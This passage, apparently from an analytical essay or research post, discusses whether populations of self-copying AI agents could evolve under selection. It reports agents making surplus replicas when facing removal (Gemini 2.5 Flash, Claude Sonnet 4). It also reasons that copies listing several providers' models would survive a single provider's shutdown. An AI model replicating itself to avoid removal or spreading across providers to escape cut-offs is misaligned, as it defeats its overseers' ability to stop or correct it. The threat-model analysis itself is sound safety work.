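Selection wouldn't necessarily favour the agents that copied themselves most readily. In the removal scenario, the agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash created an average of nine surplus replicas per trial. If each had cost $50, it would have spent $450 per trial on copies with no work to do. If copies had to cover their own costs, agents that spent little and drew little attention would probably do better, since low spending makes both an account and its credit last longer. But an agent whose instructions never led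 it to make copies would leave no successors, however much it earned.

The model itself can't evolve in this way, because every copy calls the same weights and no copy can alter them. Selection couldn't make the model better at programming, remove its refusals or improve its poor estimates of how many tokens a task will use. A clever note can work around some of these limits, but if a provider trains the model to refuse a certain request, the change applies to every copy at once. A population with varied weights might include a few members that the change didn't affect.

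An agent's behaviour can change greatly even when its model stays fixed. Claude Sonnet 4 never created surplus replicas in the overload scenario, but it did so in 90% of the removal trials. The weights and scaffold were the same, so the difference came from the situation and the task text. Editing an agent's standing instructions might change how readily it copies itself by a similar amount, though nobody has measured that across generations of copies.

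Selection would also be slow. If a generation takes two weeks, ten generations take about five months, and agents could rewrite their own files far more often than once a generation. An agent that notices its bill rising can change its cache setting in a minute, while selection would need generations to make the cheaper setting common. Deliberate edits would probably account for most of the early improvement, and selection would determine which edits lasted.

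The choice of model is one of the settings that can vary. If most copies in a population listed only one provider's model and that provider cut them off, only the copies that also listed another company's model, and had an account there, would survive. Their successors would inherit the longer list, so each incomplete shutdown would leave a population that depended less on any single provider.
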